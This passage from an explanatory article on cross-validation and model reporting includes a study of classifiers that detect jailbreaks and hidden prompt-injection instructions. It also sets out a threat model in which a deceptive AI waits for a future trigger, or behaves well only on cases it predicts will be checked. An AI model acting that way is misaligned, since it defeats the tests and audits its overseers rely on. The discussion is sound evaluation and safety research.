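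Where the conditions hold, weighting can greatly improve the choice of model. In one simulation, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted straight lines to 150 noisy points on a curve. The old inputs were centred on 1 and the new ones on 2, so half of the new inputs were above 2 but only about three of the 150 old ones were. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how strongly the fit itself favoured points typical of the new inputs. Over 1,000 datasets, the squared error on new data averaged 0.356 when they chose this setting by ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 when they used the weighted version. The best choice for each dataset would have given 0.069. Estimating the densities with the help of 100 new inputs without outcomes raised the error only slightly. However, the simulation had only one input variable, with normal densities.

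### Leaving out a whole source

When data come from several hospitals, trials or websites, leave-one-source-out testing offers a more direct check. It is grouped cross-validation in which each fold is a whole source. Chekroud and colleagues used it when they trained on four trials and tested on the fifth.

The proof of unbiasedness applies here too, with sources in place of observations. If the existing sources and the next one are independent draws from the same population of sources, the average score is an unbiased estimate of how well a model trained on all but one of the sources will do on a new source. But researchers usually take whatever sources they can get rather than sampling them at random, and an average over only a few sources is imprecise. The average also can't reflect a change that will affect every future source, such as a new treatment.

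Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied the method to classifiers that detect attacks on language models. The attacks include requests for harmful content, as well as instructions hidden in an email or web page to hijack an AI agent. The classifiers were activation probes, which are simple classifiers that use the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a text. Fomin combined 18 public datasets, containing 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious, and merged two closely related datasets before testing. The table compares five-fold cross-validation with leaving out one dataset at a time.

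| Language model | AUC, five-fold | AUC, whole dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Separate test sets from the same sources did not reveal the problem. For Llama-3.1-8B they gave an AUC of 0.997.

Six of the 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could often get the label right by recognising where a prompt came from. The source was easy to recognise, since a classifier trained on the same activations identified it 89% of the time. But the single-class datasets do not explain the whole gap. On five datasets with a more even mix of classes, accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points when Fomin left out the whole dataset. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular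 datasets hardly changed the AUC, and Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap.

Some of the gap in AUC may come from pooling scores across models, as in Forman and Scholz's news articles, because models that each lack a whole dataset differ much more than models trained on random folds. But accuracy on a single dataset, which involves no pooling, also fell. The largest drop was from 94.5% on the official test set to 69.1% when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training.

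The average accuracy across datasets is also a poor guide to accuracy on a new one. For the Llama probe, accuracy on the left-out datasets averaged 80.6% but ranged from 43% to 99.6%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. If the 17 datasets were a random sample of all such datasets, the average would have a standard error of about 4 points, even with 105,000 prompts. Fomin's 95% interval for the pooled AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, does not account for the differences between datasets.

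Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the data or removing the directions in the activations that best identified the source. The best improved accuracy by 0.7 points and the worst reduced it by 1.75. He warns that leaving out datasets still overestimates a classifier's performance if the datasets were built by similar methods, and that the estimate can be too high or too low if the datasets do not resemble real traffic. The test also does not measure how well a classifier withstands attackers who adapt to it.

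### Other probes that fail on new data

Probes for other purposes show similar drops. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that grade language learners' proficiency from their writing. Their agreement with human grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.587 on texts from the same collections as the training data and 0.379 on texts from other collections. Their average lead over a simple baseline fell from 0.141 to 0.043. The probes had apparently learned features that correlated with proficiency in the training texts, such as the language or topic.

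Cross-validation could also have misled anyone choosing which layer of the network to probe. In the larger models, the middle layers scored best on familiar collections but unexpectedly lost accuracy on new ones.

Probes for telling true statements from false ones have failed when the statements were changed in ways as simple as adding a negation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore prioritises performance on new kinds of data, although it still uses cross-validation to choose which layer to probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes struggle with very long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

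### Can tests of an AI system match its use?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether test data can ever come from the same distribution as the cases a system meets in use. One side argues that the two always differ, if only in date, and that a deceptive system could exploit the difference. For example, it might behave well until someone published the prime factors of a large number that nobody could factor when the system was trained. Developers could not include those factors in a test because they would not know them, so the system would pass however many cases they tried.

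On this view, developers should rely less on the i.i.d. assumption and more on checking randomly chosen outputs during use. If the system cannot predict which outputs people will check, the checked outputs are a random sample of all its outputs, so their failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the overall rate, even if the training data came from a different population.

Critics reply that checking randomly chosen cases is ordinary validation, because random choice gives the checked and unchecked cases the same distribution and so the usual i.i.d. guarantee applies. Random checks also have a weakness similar to the one they are meant to avoid, because a system that could predict which cases would be checked could behave well only on those.

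The two sides largely agree that training data resembling the cases in use help a system perform well, and that test data resembling those cases are what justify trusting its measured performance. They disagree more about what counts as a check when the right answer is impractical to obtain. One proposal is to accept an output if the system can justify it convincingly to a person. The objection is that people can find a false answer convincing.

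Random checks can also miss rare failures. If 1,000 independent checks find none, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Checks that find no failures before an event, such as the publication of those prime factors, also don't show how the system will behave afterwards, so developers would have to keep checking for as long as the system is in use.

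## How should models be chosen and results reported?

Before splitting any data, an analyst needs to decide which future cases the model is for, because that decision determines how the data should be split and what the score will not measure.

### Matching the split to the use

| Intended use | Split that imitates it | What the split still cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| New cases from the same source | Random folds with equal class proportions | Accuracy after the source changes |
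| New people | All of a person's records in one fold | Whether the people in the study resemble future users |
| Later dates | Training on earlier data and testing on later data, with a gap to match the forecasting delay | The effect of events unlike any in the record |
| New places | Folds that reproduce the distances from map locations to the nearest measurements | Accuracy in conditions that no measured place has |
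| New institutions | One whole institution held out at a time | Accuracy at kinds of institution missing from the data |

Many models have several of these uses at once. Suppose five hospitals each supplied the same number of new patients in each of four years, and the model is for future patients at other hospitals. For each hospital in turn, the analyst trains on the first three years at the other four hospitals and tests on the fourth year at the one left out. Each training set then contains 60% of the data, and the five test sets together contain only 25%. The estimate is noisier than one from random folds, but the tests match the intended use more closely.

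Changing how the data are split won't reveal that a predictor is unavailable when people use the model. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, describe a sepsis-detection model that the health technology company Epic released to American hospitals. One of its predictors was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors typically do after diagnosing sepsis. Every fold includes that predictor, so the score is too good under any split. The analyst has to check whether each predictor's value will be known when the prediction is made.

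### Choosing among candidates

All the candidate models should be scored on the same folds, so that the noise they share cancels when their scores are compared. A common convention, the one-standard-error rule, is to pick the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best. However, the standard error of one score is a poor measure of the uncertainty in the difference between two. In the earlier example with 1,600 test cases, each score was three times as noisy as the difference between them. If the worse model was the simpler one, the rule would usually select it, although a direct comparison would nearly always favour the better one.

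When two models' scores are practically tied, the analyst needs another reason to choose between them. Two yes/no classifiers that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on up to 40% of cases, if they never err on the same one. Kapoor and colleagues point out that equally accurate models can also differ in fairness and interpretability. They also warn that a new method can look better than it is if researchers compare it with a poorly tuned baseline.

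### Alternatives to cross-validation

The main alternatives for estimating a model's error differ in what they cost and which error they measure.

| Method | Bias | Noise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | Error usually slightly too high | Tests every case, but the losses are correlated | Ten fits |
| Separate test set | None for the tested model | Depends on the size of the test set | One fit, but fewer training cases |
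| .632+ bootstrap | Often small, but with no guarantee | Often lower than for cross-validation in small samples | Dozens to hundreds of fits |
| External validation | None for the population sampled | High if there are few sites | New data |

**A separate test set.** If an analyst sets cases aside before any modelling and uses them once, the result is an unbiased estimate of the fitted model's error, with a simple confidence interval. For a true accuracy of $p$ and a 95% interval of $\pm w$, the required number of independent test cases is

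$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

For 80% accuracy and ±2 percentage points, this is $3.84\times0.16/0.0004\approx1{,}537$. An interval of ±5 points takes 246 cases, and ±1 point takes 6,147.

A test set must be larger when one class is rare or when it includes several records from the same person. If 10% of cases are positive, 1,537 cases include only about 154 positives. If the model detects 80% of positives, the interval for that figure is about ±6 points, and narrowing it to ±2 would take about 15,400 cases. If each person contributes four records, and losses on the same person's records have a correlation of 0.4, the variance is $1+3\times0.4=2.2$ times as large as with independent records. The test set then needs about 3,380 records from 845 people, instead of 1,537 independent records.

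Setting cases aside for testing also leaves fewer for training. Suppose a method's average error after training on $m$ cases is $0.19+20/m$, and the analyst has 2,000 cases. Holding out 1,537 leaves 463 for training, which raises the error from 20% to 23.3%. If the analyst then refits the model to all 2,000 cases, the test result will overstate its error by about 3.3 percentage points. Ten-fold cross-validation would overstate it by only 0.1 points. A separate test set is therefore most attractive when data are plentiful. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, whose comparison stopped at 10,000 observations, consider simple hold-out intervals increasingly plausible for larger i.i.d. datasets.

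The **.632+ bootstrap** uses many samples, each drawn at random with replacement from the $n$ cases and each of size $n$. A sample misses any given case with probability $(1-1/n)^n\approx0.368$, so it contains about 63.2% of the distinct cases. The analyst fits a model to each sample and tests it on the cases missing from that sample. The average error, $E_1$, is usually too high because each model is fitted to fewer distinct cases than the full dataset contains. The training error, $E_0$, is usually too low.

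Efron's 1983 .632 estimate gives a weight of 0.632 to the error on cases left out of each bootstrap sample and 0.368 to the training error. This estimate is too low when labels are assigned by coin flip and the model fits them perfectly. The .632+ version, which Efron and Tibshirani introduced in 1997, gives the training error less weight the more the model overfits.

1. Estimate $\gamma$, the error rate the model would have if the predictors and labels were unrelated, by comparing every prediction with every label.
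2. Calculate the relative overfitting, $R=(E_1-E_0)/(\gamma-E_0)$. It is normally between 0, for no overfitting, and 1, for a model no better than chance on new cases.
3. Set the weight on $E_1$ to $w=0.632/(1-0.368R)$.
4. The estimate is $(1-w)E_0+wE_1$.

For a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier on coin-flip labels, $E_0=0$ and $E_1=\gamma=0.5$. This gives $R=1$ and $w=1$, so the estimate is the correct 50%. For a model with $E_0=0.10$, $E_1=0.25$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the weight is 0.73 and the estimate is 21.0%, compared with 19.5% for the fixed weights.

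Efron and Tibshirani found that the .632+ estimate substantially outperformed cross-validation in 24 simulation experiments. But its weights are a rule of thumb, and its confidence intervals were not among the five methods that Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues shortlisted in their comparison. It also complicates tuning, because a bootstrap sample repeats some cases and an analyst who cross-validates within the sample has to keep all copies of a case in the same fold.

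**External validation.** The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) classifies random test sets, cross-validation and the bootstrap as internal validation, because all three use data from the same population as the training data. Measuring how the model performs in another population requires data from that population.

Testing a model at one outside site is rarely enough to show how well it will perform at others. Suppose a model's error rate averages 20% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 5 points between them. Testing 1,540 patients at one hospital measures the error rate there to within ±2 points, but the margin is ±10 points if that result is used to estimate the average across hospitals. Testing 154 patients at each of ten randomly chosen hospitals reduces that margin to ±3.7 points. Collins and colleagues hold that there is "no such thing as a validated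 prediction model", and prefer the word "evaluation".

### When ordinary k-fold is enough

Ordinary k-fold cross-validation is adequate when each row is a separate case, future cases will come from the same source, and every step that uses the data takes place inside the folds. According to Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, earlier comparisons largely agree that ten-fold cross-validation, with or without repetition, gives reliable point estimates under these conditions. Caution is still needed when the sample is very small, the model is unstable, or the search over settings is long.

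The requirements are looser for someone who only needs to rank models. Kapoor and colleagues describe companies that have already decided to deploy a model and only need to choose one. A social media company that predicts clicks soon learns whether its predictions were right, so an inflated score does little harm if the best model still ranks first. A scientist who claims that an outcome is predictable often has no such feedback, and the claim depends on the score itself.

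### A worked report

Suppose a clinic has data on 200 adults with asthma, each of whom made four visits. It wants to predict whether a new patient will have an asthma attack in the month after a visit. An attack followed 320 of the 800 visits. The analyst must choose among 30 settings for the model. The results below are invented.

A misleading report might read:

> We compared 30 settings by ten-fold cross-validation on 800 observations. The best model predicts asthma attacks with 91% accuracy (95% interval 89–93%).

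Every number here could be correctly calculated. But if the analyst split the data by visit, then for each test visit the training data contained on average 2.7 of that patient's three other visits, so the test did not measure performance on new patients. The 91% is also the best of 30 scores, and the interval treats 800 visits by 200 people as independent. The report does not describe the population or mention that always predicting "no attack" would be right 60% of the time.

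A sounder analysis goes as follows.

1. Choose 20 patients at random and set aside all 80 of their visits.
2. Divide the other 180 patients into five inner folds of 36, and cross-validate all 30 settings. Calculate any averages or scales used in preprocessing from the training patients only. This takes 150 fits.
3. Refit the best setting to all 180 patients and test it on the 20 set aside.
4. Repeat for 25 random choices of 20 patients, which takes 3,775 fits in total, and average the accuracies.
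5. Calculate a corrected resampled-t interval. If the 25 accuracies have a standard deviation of 7 points, the standard error is $7\sqrt{1/25+20/180}\approx2.7$ points. With 24 degrees of freedom, the 95% margin is $2.06\times2.7\approx5.6$ points.
6. Repeat the tuning on all 200 patients to produce the final model.

The report could then read:

> We estimated how well our method, including tuning, predicts an asthma attack in the month after a visit by an adult new to this clinic. The data cover 200 adults who joined the clinic between 2022 and 2024 and made four visits each. An attack followed 320 of the 800 visits. In each of 25 random splits, we held out all visits by 20 patients and used five-fold cross-validation on the other 180 to choose among 30 settings, keeping each patient's visits in the same fold. Accuracy on the held-out visits averaged 78% (95% corrected resampled-t interval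 72–84%), compared with 60% for always predicting no attack. The method detected 70% of attacks (61–79%) and gave false alarms at 17% of visits not followed by an attack (11–23%). We did not test it at other clinics or on patients who joined later.

The interval treats patients as the independent units, which is a reasonable extension of the interval method, but Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested that method only on independent rows. The 78% also describes the modelling method rather than the final model. To measure the final model's accuracy to within ±5 points, the clinic would need about 264 new patients with one visit each. If it wanted predictions for patients it already follows, it should instead test on each patient's later visits, and the accuracy might well be higher.

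### What reporting standards require

Two recent checklists cover most of what a sound report contains. REFORMS has 32 items for any science that uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on it, and *Science Advances* published it in 2024. TRIPOD+AI has 27 main items for medical prediction models and replaced a 2015 version that focused on regression.

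| Element | REFORMS | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Population the claim is about, and why the data represent it | Target population, intended use, and number and location of centres |
| Split | Details of the folds or test set, and treatment of related or duplicate records | How the researchers used and divided the data |
| Tuning | How the researchers chose the settings and the final model | All model-building steps, including tuning, and the method of internal validation |
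| Sample size | Numbers of individuals and rows, and cases in each class | Justification of the size, and participants and outcomes in each analysis |
| Uncertainty | Estimates of uncertainty and how the researchers calculated them | Confidence intervals, including for key subgroups |
| Limits | Evidence of external validity, and contexts where the findings may not hold | Limitations, and any differences between development and evaluation data |

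A fully reported analysis can still be unsound. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model, so researchers could comply while openly describing a split by visit rather than by patient. REFORMS comes closer to a rule, because it includes a question about how researchers dealt with related records and gives keeping a patient's samples together as an example. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a separate tool for judging quality, with 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its evaluation.

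The standards are still developing. The EQUATOR Network's *TRIPOD + AI statement* page, last updated in January 2025, lists extensions for clustered data and for studies that use large language models. According to the page, researchers should keep using the 2015 explanatory paper until a new one is ready. Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026) have published a plan for a further extension on reporting analysis code.

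Reporting appears to be poor, though much of the evidence concerns studies older than these checklists. Collins and colleagues cite many reviews that found missing details in reports of prediction models. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review of 100 neuropsychiatry studies that claimed to predict patient outcomes, 45 of which reported only how well the model fitted its training data. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST because many studies did not report tuning or safeguards against leakage. The reviewers expected that ratings under the new version would mostly reflect missing information rather than demonstrated bias.

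Checklists may still improve reporting. In 2018, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included code and data. After the organisers introduced a checklist in 2019, the share rose to over 75%, although sharing remained optional. The comparison has no control group, so other changes in the field may explain part of the rise. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) presents a scoring system that should make compliance with the new medical standard easier to measure.

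### Is a well-matched split enough?

Keevers (2019) argues in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* that even a carefully obtained cross-validation score cannot establish that a model is fit for use.

- **Labels can be wrong or disputed.** Psychiatrists once treated schizophrenia and bipolar disorder as separate conditions, but Keevers says they now see them as a spectrum. A model that reproduced the old labels would seem worse today without having changed. Where experts disagree about the labels, he regards test accuracy as a check of consistency rather than correctness.
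- **Cases can be missing.** Cross-validation still works if they are missing completely at random. But if a dataset on incomes contains only men, the score may not apply to women. If a person's income also affects whether they appear in the data, Keevers considers cross-validation nearly worthless without background information.
- **The metric can miss the goal.** If 0.2% of transactions are fraudulent, a detector that never reports fraud is 99.8% accurate. For a goal such as an efficient and fair transport system, people may not agree on any single metric.
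- **Using the model can change the outcome.** A trader's own orders move share prices, so a test on past prices misjudges what a strategy would have earned.

Keevers considers cross-validation appropriate for structured problems with an objective measure of success, such as chess or Go. For other problems, he would also check the source of the data, limit the model to well-understood situations, monitor it in use, and invite outside reviewers to challenge its assumptions.

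Researchers who study dependent data put more emphasis on how the data are split. Rabinowicz and Rosset, Varoquaux, and Linnenbrink and colleagues all recommend making the test resemble the intended use, so that the score measures the performance the user cares about. Keevers also recommends holding out whole schools to predict results at new schools, and testing forecasts only on later data, but warns that analysts may not know the right structure in advance. The argument for matched splits is strong when the problem is how the cases were sampled, but it does not apply to faulty labels or a badly chosen metric.

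Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of patients, and clerks mislabel a random 10% of the test set. The measured error is $0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1=14\%$, well above the true 5%. If the clerks' errors instead follow a consistent pattern, a flexible model can learn that pattern and appear perfect while being wrong about 10% of patients. A separate test set with the same faulty labels would be just as misleading as cross-validation. The remedy is to check a random sample of the labels against a more reliable source.
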